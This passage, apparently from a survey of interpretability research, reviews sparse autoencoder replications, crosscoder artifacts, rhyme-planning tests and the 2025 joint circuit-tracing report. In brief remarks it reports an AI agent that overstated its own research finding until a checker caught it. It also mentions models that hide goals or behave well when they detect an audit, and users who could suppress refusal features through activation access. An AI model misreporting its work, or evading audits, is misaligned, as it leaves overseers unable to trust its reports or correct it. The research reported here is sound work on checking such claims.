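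Early replications mostly tested whether other people could also get readable features. Outsiders reproduced Conjecture's earlier success on simulated data, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team shared an informal update with replications and negative results from work that hadn't met its standard for a paper. Other groups soon extracted readable features from much larger models. Testing whether a model uses these features was harder, because nobody has a list of the model's true concepts to compare them with.

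### How a convincing explanation can be wrong

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes how a researcher can wrongly label a feature "reasoning" even when the label fits every passage they checked. Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing a model's step-by-step answers with its direct answers and picking the features whose activity differs most. But step-by-step answers also contain more words like "Wait" and "But", so a feature that detects only those words could rank near the top. Testing the feature on new text that contains those words but no reasoning would reveal the mistake.

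Some patterns in the text itself survive even in a network with random parameters, so a researcher should repeat the analysis on a random copy of the model. Trying a much simpler method is also worthwhile, because if it works equally well, the result is weak evidence for the complicated one.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature and watching the output. This test also needs a control, because almost any change to a model has some effect. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI agent that studied how a language model handles unanswerable questions. The agent claimed to have found an important circuit, but disabling it had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling components at random. MechEvalAgent, an automated checker, detected the contradiction. It also reran another agent's study and got a score of 0.72 instead of 0.66 in all three reruns.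 Even when the new score is better, an unexplained difference counts as a failed replication.

### Random models

In January 2025, Heap and three colleagues at the University of Bristol published *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which extended Anthropic's random-model check to much larger models. They wanted to know whether a high score for a feature's description shows that the SAE found something the model had learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they replaced with random numbers of similar size. A language model then wrote and graded the feature descriptions.

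For the largest model, the scores from the trained and random networks overlapped. Random copies of the smallest models scored lower, which agrees with Anthropic's result on its one-layer model. Anthropic's check was a good one, but its result didn't carry over to larger models.

Heap and colleagues also confirmed that the score could drop. When they gave a word a new random vector each time it occurred, the descriptions did little better than chance. An ordinary random network uses the same vector for a word each time, so an SAE can find a feature for "Tuesday" in it.

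The features from trained models still differed from those of random ones. The researchers used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. A feature that responds to a single word has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but not of random ones, which suggests that training produced more abstract features there. The paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and was later retitled to attribute the problem to the scores rather than the SAEs, which fits this evidence better.

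Averaging the scores can also mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an extreme case, an SAE that would have an excellent average score because most of its features each detect one particular pair of words, even though a few uninterpretable features do the rest of the reconstruction. They recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

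### Simple baselines

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should help with some practical task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025) with 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. At the time, they knew of only two papers in which SAEs had failed to help with such a task.

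They used SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. For each question, they picked the features (usually 16 or 128) whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a classifier on those features alone. The main baseline was an ordinary probe on the raw activations, and they also tried four other standard methods. They expected SAEs to help most in difficult conditions, such as very few examples or many wrong labels.

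If a hundred equally good classifiers each have a random error of about 0.01 in their test score, the highest-scoring one will look about 0.025 better than it is. To avoid rewarding this luck, the researchers chose the best method for each question on one set of examples and scored it on another. They did this once with SAEs among the options and once without.

With plenty of data, SAE probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 questions, and having them available made the average result slightly worse. When data was scarce or classes were imbalanced, SAE probes were chosen more often but still did not improve the average result. They also did no better than ordinary probes when some labels were wrong. On eight sets of altered test questions, including some in another language and some with cartoon characters in place of historical figures, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones.

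One of these tests was to detect whether a sentence mentions a living room. One of the eight features the SAE probe relied on was for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the score on the altered sentences by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So readable features helped the researchers repair a classifier, but not enough to make SAEs the better tool overall.

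Anthropic researchers found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had a slight advantage over an ordinary probe in detecting biology-related misuse. The SAE method used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, so the ordinary probe was at a disadvantage if it read only one position. When Kantamneni and colleagues let their baseline probe read the whole prompt too, SAEs had no consistent advantage.

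Kantamneni and colleagues had posted earlier results some months before their paper. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they said their results were "now substantially more negative". They then published the paper at ICML 2025, so it passed formal review after its main result was public.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in March 2025, in the test of harmful prompts that Nanda later discussed with 80,000 Hours. They had expected a classifier based on a few SAE features to cope better with new jailbreaks because it would ignore accidental patterns in the training data. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 others, which included unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful.

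On the new prompts, the ordinary probe had a 99.9 per cent chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About twenty features could, but they did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. It scored only about 0.001 lower than a probe trained on the original activations when tested on the training data, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts. The SAE was evidently discarding information that mattered for unfamiliar prompts.

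The SAE did help the team find a flaw in the data, although this made the SAE's own result look worse. One of its best features for detecting harmful prompts turned out to respond to question marks, because the harmless examples included questions and the harmful ones were all instructions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe too. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they might never have noticed the problem with ordinary probes alone.

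### Features that seem to belong to one model

Developers make a chat model by further training a base model, which only continues text. A crosscoder is a dictionary of features shared between the two models. Each feature has one activation but two directions, one per model. When Anthropic researchers introduced the method in October 2024, they found features whose direction in the base model had shrunk to zero length. Chat training seemed to have created these concepts.

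Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, suspected that the training method had produced many of them by accident. The crosscoder pays a penalty of

penalty = f × (length of base direction + length of chat direction)

for each feature, where f is the feature's activation. Suppose f is 1, and a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. If the penalty is 0.8 per unit of length, training chooses the length x that minimises

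(strength − x)² + 0.8x.

The minimum is at x = strength − 0.4. The chat direction shrinks to 0.6 and the base direction to zero, so a concept that both models have seems to belong only to the chat model.

A crosscoder can also represent one concept with two features, one that seems to exist only in the chat model and one that seems to exist only in the base model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs pointing in exactly the same direction.

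They trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and 3,176 features appeared to exist only in the chat model. For each one, they measured how much it helped to explain the base model's activations. A feature that the base model lacks should hardly help, but most of the 3,176 failed this test. A crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently had the same problem, so it wasn't specific to one training run.

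The fix kept only the most active features in each batch of text and did not penalise length. After this change, most of the features that appeared to be chat-only really were, including one for false statements by the user and several for different reasons to refuse a request.

To test whether the new features affected behaviour, the researchers added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. The half that the crosscoder ranked as most specific to the chat model closed 50 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions at the start of an answer, compared with 6 per cent for the other half. The same ranking didn't pick out the important features in the original crosscoder. The correction gave other researchers a better tool, although Minder and colleagues tested it mainly on the middle layers of small models.

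### Partly random dictionaries

The most thorough challenge of 2026 was *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues released in February. They first simulated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. Real SAEs often have at least 32 features per dimension, but earlier tests on simulated data had typically used about two, which makes the features much easier to recover.

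When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, each of the four SAE designs explained 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, including the Matryoshka design, which Google DeepMind had used for Gemma Scope 2. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent, compared with nearly all when every feature was equally common. The designs mostly missed rare features, which is a serious weakness for safety work because a hidden goal might seldom be active.

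Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models but restricted part of each SAE to random values. In one version, every feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. These SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones, with 0.79 versus 0.85 for reconstructing activations and 0.88 versus 0.90 for automatic descriptions. The two kinds did about equally well at changing one fact about a city without changing others.

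However, an SAE could learn a great deal while staying "close." The rule allowed a cosine similarity as low as 0.8, and since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a feature could also have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction. By comparison, a random direction in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02 to a given concept.

The stricter version fixed the directions completely, which lowered reconstruction to 0.58 and the score for changing facts from about 0.73 to around 0.6. The score for detecting a concept with a single feature barely changed. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance, so a good score on that test is poor evidence that training found anything. The other two tests do distinguish ordinary SAEs from fully random directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers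 evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves.

### Known and unknown concepts

In June 2025, Peng, Movva and colleagues defended SAEs in *Position* while accepting the negative results. They point out that in every task where SAEs did worse than other methods, someone had specified the concept beforehand. That includes a large test by Wu and colleagues, in which simply asking a language model whether a text contained a concept worked better than using an SAE. SAEs should be more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. For example, a researcher studying what makes people click on a headline could use an SAE to get a long list of candidates.

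The distinction is reasonable, and Google DeepMind's discovery of the question marks fits it well. But the advantage still needs testing against simple methods, since Kantamneni and colleagues also found accidental patterns in their data by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. One of the two positive results that Peng and colleagues discuss in most detail is Movva's own earlier work.

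Samuel Marks, who had led Anthropic's auditing game, objected to the Google DeepMind team's conclusion in an exchange about the post. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten an ordinary probe, because the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts, and that could be false however good the SAE is. A member of the team replied that detecting harmful intent is important in practice, and that the conclusion rested on several failures, not just this one.

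Marks seems right about the classifiers. But his argument doesn't explain away the information the SAE discarded, because a complete dictionary would have kept it.

Marks also thought that some of the bad news concerned interpretability as a whole. In his own auditing game, searching the training data by meaning had been a good alternative to using an SAE. In another study, he and his colleagues had used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, and other researchers later did well by simply deleting gendered words. These results make the SAE's successes less impressive and suggest that people need to look inside a model less often than he had believed.

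### A rhyme that outsiders can't check

Peng and colleagues' other main example is Anthropic's March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which included an experiment on rhyme. The model had to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model began the second line. When researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", the ending changed, but only if they did this at the line break. This suggested that the model plans its rhyme in advance. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time.

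Outsiders don't have access to Claude or its dictionary of 30 million features, and Anthropic didn't report how strongly it changed the features. So Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested the idea on four small open models with public cross-layer transcoders, using one consumer graphics card. He tried seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. In each, the intervention worked at only one position, as it had in Claude, but that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word. Intervening at the line break had no effect on the rhyme.

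That is the expected result if a model chooses its rhyme at the last moment. The effect was large enough to change the model's output in only two of the seven combinations.

Jacopin found his features by a different method from Anthropic's, so he might have missed the ones that represent a plan. To avoid this problem, he replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he replaced nothing. That difference was too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance. This is fairly strong evidence that these models don't store a planned rhyme at the line break.

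Jacopin's result is much weaker evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which he estimates is a hundred to a thousand times larger. He calls it a boundary condition, not a refutation. Hanna and Ameisen reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3 models in 2026 and argued that planning emerges as models grow, so their finding and Jacopin's could both be right.

A reviewer improved Jacopin's paper by pointing out that a change at the last position acts directly on the next word, so its success reveals little about when the model chose the rhyme. In response, Jacopin repeated the test with random features, which also had their greatest effect at the last position, though that effect was much weaker. In the new paper, he also corrected his earlier description of an experiment as replicating Anthropic's result, explaining that it had reproduced only the existence of a single effective position.

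### How long corrections took

The table counts the months from the first publication of each claim to the first public version of the test.

| Claim | Published | Test | Months | What made the test possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High description scores show learned features | October 2023 | Heap and colleagues | 15 | Pythia models and open evaluation code |
| SAE features help with practical tasks | October 2023 | Kantamneni and colleagues | 16 | Gemma Scope and Llama Scope |
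| The same, for harmful prompts | October 2023 | Smith and colleagues | 17 | The team's willingness to report its own failure |
| Crosscoders reveal concepts new to the chat model | October 2024 | Minder and colleagues | 6 | Open Gemma models and a second, independent crosscoder |
| Good test scores show that an SAE found real features | October 2023 | Korznikov and colleagues | 28 | SAEBench and a public training library |
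| Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes | March 2025 | Jacopin | 18, unresolved | Open models and transcoders, but not Claude's |

The October 2023 dates are rough, since Anthropic's paper started the enthusiasm but didn't make every later claim in this form. The crosscoder correction was probably quick because the claim was specific. Anyone with both models could check whether a supposedly missing concept was really missing. The hope that SAEs would be useful was vaguer, so researchers first had to agree on a task where failure would count against SAEs.

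Formal review didn't prompt any of the SAE corrections. Kantamneni and colleagues' paper appeared at ICML five months after its preprint, and by then Google DeepMind's team had made SAEs a lower priority. The team hadn't considered its results a good fit for a paper, so the results might have stayed private if there had been no informal place to publish them.

Nanda co-authored three of the tests as well as Gemma Scope. The researchers deserve credit for publishing evidence against SAEs after investing so much in them, but having an author in common makes those three tests less independent of each other than they look. The other two SAE tests share no authors with these three.

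Nobody outside Anthropic can run these controls on the features it found in Claude 3 Sonnet, or repeat the rhyme experiment on the original model. Anthropic may have corrected mistakes without outsiders knowing. A count of published corrections therefore makes research on open models look less reliable than research on closed ones, even if the only difference is that more people can check the work on open models.

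## Collaboration between companies

Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell competing chatbots and recruit from the same few hundred interpretability researchers, but in August 2025 they published a joint report on circuit tracing with Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research. Circuit tracing is the method of drawing attribution graphs that Anthropic had introduced that spring.

### From Anthropic's papers to a joint report

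Anthropic described the method in *Circuit Tracing*, which tests it on an 18-layer language model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 27 March 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku and investigates ten kinds of behaviour, including planning and how the model avoids inventing facts.

On 29 May, 63 days after the Haiku study, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a free library for making attribution graphs on open-weight models. According to Anthropic, two of the study's researchers, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, mentored the two Fellows who wrote the library. For Gemma-2-2B, it used transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, so Anthropic's tool depended from the start on work that a competitor had funded and given away.

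The joint report came out on 6 August, 132 days after the Haiku study. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, says that Anthropic had spent significant time helping other organisations to understand the method and implement it properly. The partners contributed different things:

| Organisation | Main contributions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The method, support for circuit-tracer, and transcoders for Qwen3-4B made by its Fellows |
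| Google DeepMind | The Gemma Scope transcoders and a faster way to train cross-layer transcoders on Google's software |
| EleutherAI | A second library for attribution graphs, and a training library for groups with few processors |
| Goodfire | Its own implementation, tested on a circuit that researchers had already studied |
| Decode Research | The website where people make and share graphs |

### What the partners found

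By August there were three implementations of the method, and Lindsey and colleagues report that these reproduced many of Anthropic's original findings on small models and produced some new ones. For example, Llama 3.2 1B has features that mark where a clause ends, and it uses them on ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" could be the object of "changed" or the subject of a new clause. When researchers altered these features, the model continued the sentence differently.

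Some mechanisms looked oddly clumsy. To find a rhyme for "bent", for example, models seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with a few features specific to the right sound. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model really adds up rough clues like these or the transcoder split one neat feature into several untidy ones.

Goodfire chose a case where the mechanism was already known, so that it could compare results. GPT-2 can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, who later co-wrote circuit-tracer, and two colleagues found that certain neurons do this by suppressing years before the starting year and promoting later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes training a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and looking for the same mechanism.

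The match was only partial. One of the most influential features promoted later years, especially those after 60, regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another worked only for starting years between 6 and 14. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

Hanna and colleagues had combined results from many prompts, but Goodfire chose its features from the graph of a single prompt about 1711, so it isn't surprising that one feature specialised in years around 11. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrow features also result from training, which rewards a transcoder for using few features at a time. Drawing graphs for 1742, 1785 and other years would show whether every period has its own specialised features.

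### Eleven kinds of transcoder

The largest piece of joint work was a comparison of transcoder designs. Four teams shared out eleven types, according to Lin, and trained and tested them on several models. They judged each design mainly by its replacement score. An attribution graph traces the influence on the model's answer backwards until it reaches either the words of the prompt or an error node, which stands for something the transcoder failed to reproduce. The score is

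replacement score = influence from words / (influence from words + influence from errors).

A score of 0.7 means that 70 per cent of the influence traces back to the prompt.

For a fair comparison, the teams had to make the two kinds of transcoder similar in size. In GPT-2, which has 12 layers, an ordinary transcoder for every layer needs 12 sets of numbers to read features from the model and 12 to write them back. A cross-layer transcoder also needs 12 sets for reading but 78 for writing, because each layer writes to itself and all later ones. The teams therefore gave the cross-layer transcoder 32,768 features per layer and the ordinary ones 131,072. This makes the totals similar, at about 2.9 million (90 × 32,768) and 3.1 million (24 × 131,072).

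Cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher than per-layer ones on both GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but Lindsey and colleagues say the per-layer ones were not dramatically worse. This helps a student with one graphics card, who can train per-layer transcoders a few layers at a time, whereas a cross-layer transcoder requires training all the layers together.

Several reasonable ideas failed. Adding a simple direct connection to a per-layer transcoder made it imitate GPT-2's layers more accurately but did not improve the replacement score, though it helped somewhat on Llama. The teams also trained transcoders further so that a model running on them would make nearly the same predictions as the original. This reduced the difference between the two sets of predictions from 0.33 to 0.20 but lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705, so judging the transcoders by their predictions alone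 would have favored the set that was worse for drawing graphs.

Another result reduces storage costs. Researchers usually store a model's activations so that they can shuffle them before training, which takes a lot of disk space. The teams found that skipping the shuffling made training less stable but hardly affected the finished transcoder. EleutherAI's training library takes advantage of this by computing activations as needed and then discarding them.

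The report also openly describes the method's weaknesses. For example, transcoders break up the helix of numbers into a lookup table, and errors block many graphs. This openness matters because four of its 18 authors had also worked on Anthropic's Haiku study, and a replication that includes the inventors is less independent than one by outsiders, even if the inventors are the best people to explain why an experiment isn't working.

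### Later extensions

Circuit-tracer's graphs don't explain attention. Six days before the joint report, Anthropic published *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which partly explained attention in terms of pairs of features. Nobody had yet reproduced this on an open model.

OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University in China that was not one of the five partners, took a different approach. Its paper *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) traced circuits with a combination of SAEs and transcoders ten months before Anthropic's papers. In April 2025 the group's *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* broke attention into many small parts that are rarely active. Together with transcoders, these parts gave a clear graph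 of an induction head's behaviour in a two-layer model. A year later Neuronpedia began to host OpenMOSS's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a much larger model. According to Lin and colleagues, the website lists, for each attention feature, the pairs of features that caused the model to attend from one word to another.

Researchers can also simplify the attention itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further until most of its attention has no effect. In the resulting graphs, 90 per cent of the influence ran through 16.1 times fewer links between words on average, and computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. The graphs describe the retrained model, though, and the original GPT-2 may do the same task differently.

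The joint report listed dozens of open questions, and other researchers have worked on some of them. One was whether software could group the features in a graph, which people mostly did by hand. *ADAG* (2026) does this automatically and has a language model describe each group. The partners were also still assessing whether to limit a transcoder's active features across the whole model or separately in each layer. In November 2026, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared the two with 360 active features per token, and the whole-model limit raised the replacement score by 0.04. It raised completeness, a related measure of how much of a graph runs through features, by only 0.008, and the test used 100 prompts. *DifFRACT* (2026) extended circuit tracing to models that generate images.

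More companies joined in 2026. Hanna and Zheng Zhao adapted circuit-tracer to load transcoders that a team at Meta had trained. OpenAI, which had no part in the joint report, worked with Neuronpedia to release an interactive display of a small model that writes Python code. OpenAI had trained this model with very few connections so that people could follow them. Lin and colleagues warn that this release is not fully validated and advise researchers to use it cautiously.

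### A review by 29 authors

The January 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* had 29 authors from 18 organisations, who ran no experiments together. Lee Sharkey of Apollo Research managed the project, and the others helped write and edit sections. Schmidt Sciences funded the review and commented on drafts.

In the last part of the review, on the field's social problems, Sharkey and colleagues credit companies with advancing interpretability significantly, but say that they publish selectively, often have financial conflicts of interest and may not be very transparent. Employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the authors, and this would be a striking admission if they had all endorsed it. But a note on the first page says that the review doesn't necessarily reflect the views of any one author or employer. The note was probably needed to get 29 people to sign,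 but it means readers can't tell which authors agree with the criticism.

Sharkey and colleagues give an example of how others can misuse the field's results. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, arguing against safety rules, told a committee of the UK's House of Lords that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", referring to the "black box" nature of AI models. Sharkey and colleagues call the claim false. A list of unsolved problems from 18 organisations is good evidence that they are right, and is harder to dismiss than a denial from one company would have been.

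The review also discusses whether interpretability researchers judge their own work too leniently. It cites critics who say that these researchers leave out comparisons with simpler methods and don't agree with each other about what would count as success. One of these critics, Krishnan, argued in 2020 that if the real aim is fairness or safety, people who insist on interpretability are confusing one possible solution with the problem.

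Sharkey and colleagues answer that a method can be useful alongside others without outperforming them, and that one which comes close might soon overtake them. This is a reasonable defence of a young method, but it could excuse a weak one indefinitely. They agree that safety research should compare interpretability with the alternatives. Two large comparisons of SAEs with simple probes followed within about two months, too soon for the review to have prompted them. The review may have had more influence on its funder, Schmidt Sciences, which asked for tools that outperform alternative methods in its 2026 call for interpretability proposals.

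### Why rivals share their methods

Anthropic says it released circuit-tracer to make interpretability research easier for others, because understanding of AI lags far behind progress in capabilities. That may well be true, but sharing the library also served its own interests. Anthropic can use anything outsiders discover about transcoders, although they can't use the library on Claude. The comparison of eleven designs also gave Anthropic the results of many training runs that it didn't have to do alone.

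Researchers also change employers, and take their knowledge and friendships with them. Neel Nanda worked at Anthropic before he led a team at Google DeepMind, and Tom McGrath left Google DeepMind for Goodfire. Callum McDougall is an author of both Anthropic's Haiku study and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, which came out nine months later. Hoagy Cunningham, who led one of the two papers that made SAEs popular in 2023, is also an author of the Haiku study. When people move this often, a company can't keep a general technique to itself for long, so it may as well publish and get the credit.

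Sharing also helps companies recruit. The newsletter in which Lin announced the joint report also advertised a paid fellowship under Nanda, open to people with no research experience. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire presented a two-part video course on attribution graphs. Anyone who learns the method from it will need less training if one of those companies hires them.

It is hard to say how much each motive matters, since the only accounts come from the participants. All the motives favor collaboration on a method like circuit tracing, which helps people study a model but doesn't reveal how to build a better one.

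### Where the sharing stops

For the joint report, the partners worked on models with at most 4 billion parameters that anyone could already download. Anthropic did not release the transcoders it had trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which would be of little use without the model. The partners shared their methods and their results on open models, but each company kept its commercial models private.

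In the essay where he called for a scientific effort across the whole field, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage". He expected this to matter most in industries that put a high value on explanations, and mentioned mortgage decisions, where the law can require an explanation.

Rivalry of this kind could push other companies to spend more on the research, as Amodei hoped, but it also gives them a reason to be less open. If banks choose Claude because Anthropic can explain its decisions better than OpenAI can explain ChatGPT's, Anthropic will lose customers by publishing the technique that makes the difference. Companies might then publish techniques that work on small models but withhold those that work on their products. The circuit-tracing project shows no sign of this, but outsiders can't see the results that a company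 decides not to publish.

### Access to closed models

Some researchers want companies to let outsiders examine the models themselves. The *Open Problems* review cites a 2024 paper, *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits*, and shares four authors with it, including Sharkey. Black-box access means seeing only what goes into a model and what comes out. An auditor with only this access would struggle to catch a model that behaves well because it detects the audit.

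One proposal is for companies to offer remote access to the internals of their models, as the National Deep Inference Fabric does for open models. The main danger for a company is that someone could use the activations to copy its model. A transcoder learns to imitate part of a layer from its inputs and outputs, and a competitor with enough activations could do the same on a larger scale.

A limit on downloads would reduce this risk, because some experiments need far less data than others. Google DeepMind trained each of its Gemma Scope SAEs on activations from at least 4 billion tokens. Its test of harmful requests had 4,046 prompts, and a probe trained on one activation from each would need about a millionth as much data. A company could therefore allow probes and small patching experiments while making a copy very slow to collect. Outsiders still couldn't train their own SAEs, so the company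 would have to supply them.

Letting people change a model's activations is riskier than letting them read them, because a user could suppress whatever makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Companies would probably need to check who users are before giving them this access to the most capable models. Starting with older models would be safer, and outsiders could still use them to test many published claims.

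A company can instead invite a few outsiders in, as OpenAI has agreed to do with Goodfire and three other groups. Visitors may see training data and earlier versions of a model, which a remote service is unlikely to offer. But the company chooses whom to invite. OpenAI had earlier explored buying Goodfire, and a start-up has less reason to publish findings that embarrass the company it is assessing if that company might later buy it.

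A third, much easier arrangement would be for an outsider to write down an experiment and state in advance which result would count against the company's claim. The company would then run the experiment and publish the result either way. Jacopin's best test of rhyme planning, which replaces all the activations at the end of a poem's first line with those from a different poem, would suit this well. Anthropic could run it on Claude 3.5 Haiku without sharing any activations.

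If a company ran experiments for outsiders, they would have to trust it to run them properly, although an invited visitor could check. This arrangement also wouldn't help find problems that nobody has thought of yet, because that requires people who can explore a model freely. Trusted visitors seem the best choice for that work, and they would be more credible if somebody other than the company selected them. Running outsiders' experiments would still achieve most of the benefit at little risk when the aim is to check what a company has already claimed, and it is hard to see a good reason for refusing.

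### Whether working together was faster

Lin writes that a single team would "surely" have been slower to compare eleven kinds of transcoder. This is plausible, since four teams would need three months instead of eleven if each design took one team a month. That is the most they could save, because the estimate leaves out time spent coordinating, and a single team might have dropped the weaker designs early. Lin's website also hosted the project, so he is not a neutral judge.

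Lin also says that working together avoided duplicated effort, though Anthropic's Fellows, EleutherAI and Goodfire each wrote their own code for attribution graphs. Some duplication was useful, because when separate programs produce similar results, those results are less likely to come from a bug in one of them.

No one can know how 2025 would have gone if the companies had worked separately. The closest comparison is with SAEs. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope ten months after Anthropic's October 2023 paper, while the circuit-tracing partners had cross-layer transcoders for two open models ready in just over four months. But Gemma Scope was a far bigger project, and the later one could reuse Gemma Scope's transcoders, along with software and experience that didn't exist in 2023.

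OpenMOSS had its own method for tracing circuits before Anthropic published one, and a month after Anthropic's papers it was drawing graphs that included attention, though it was not a partner. Reading the papers was apparently enough for a capable team. A student without OpenMOSS's experience gained more from the free library and the website. The joint report mainly added the comparison of transcoders and an honest list of faults. Both are valuable, but they would probably have appeared eventually in several smaller papers.

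A method's ease of use may affect its spread more than the number of companies working on it. Outsiders waited two months for a public library that could trace circuits, but Nanda's invited commentary on the Jacobian lens already included a replication. It helped that Anthropic had shown him the work early and that the lens needs no trained transcoder.
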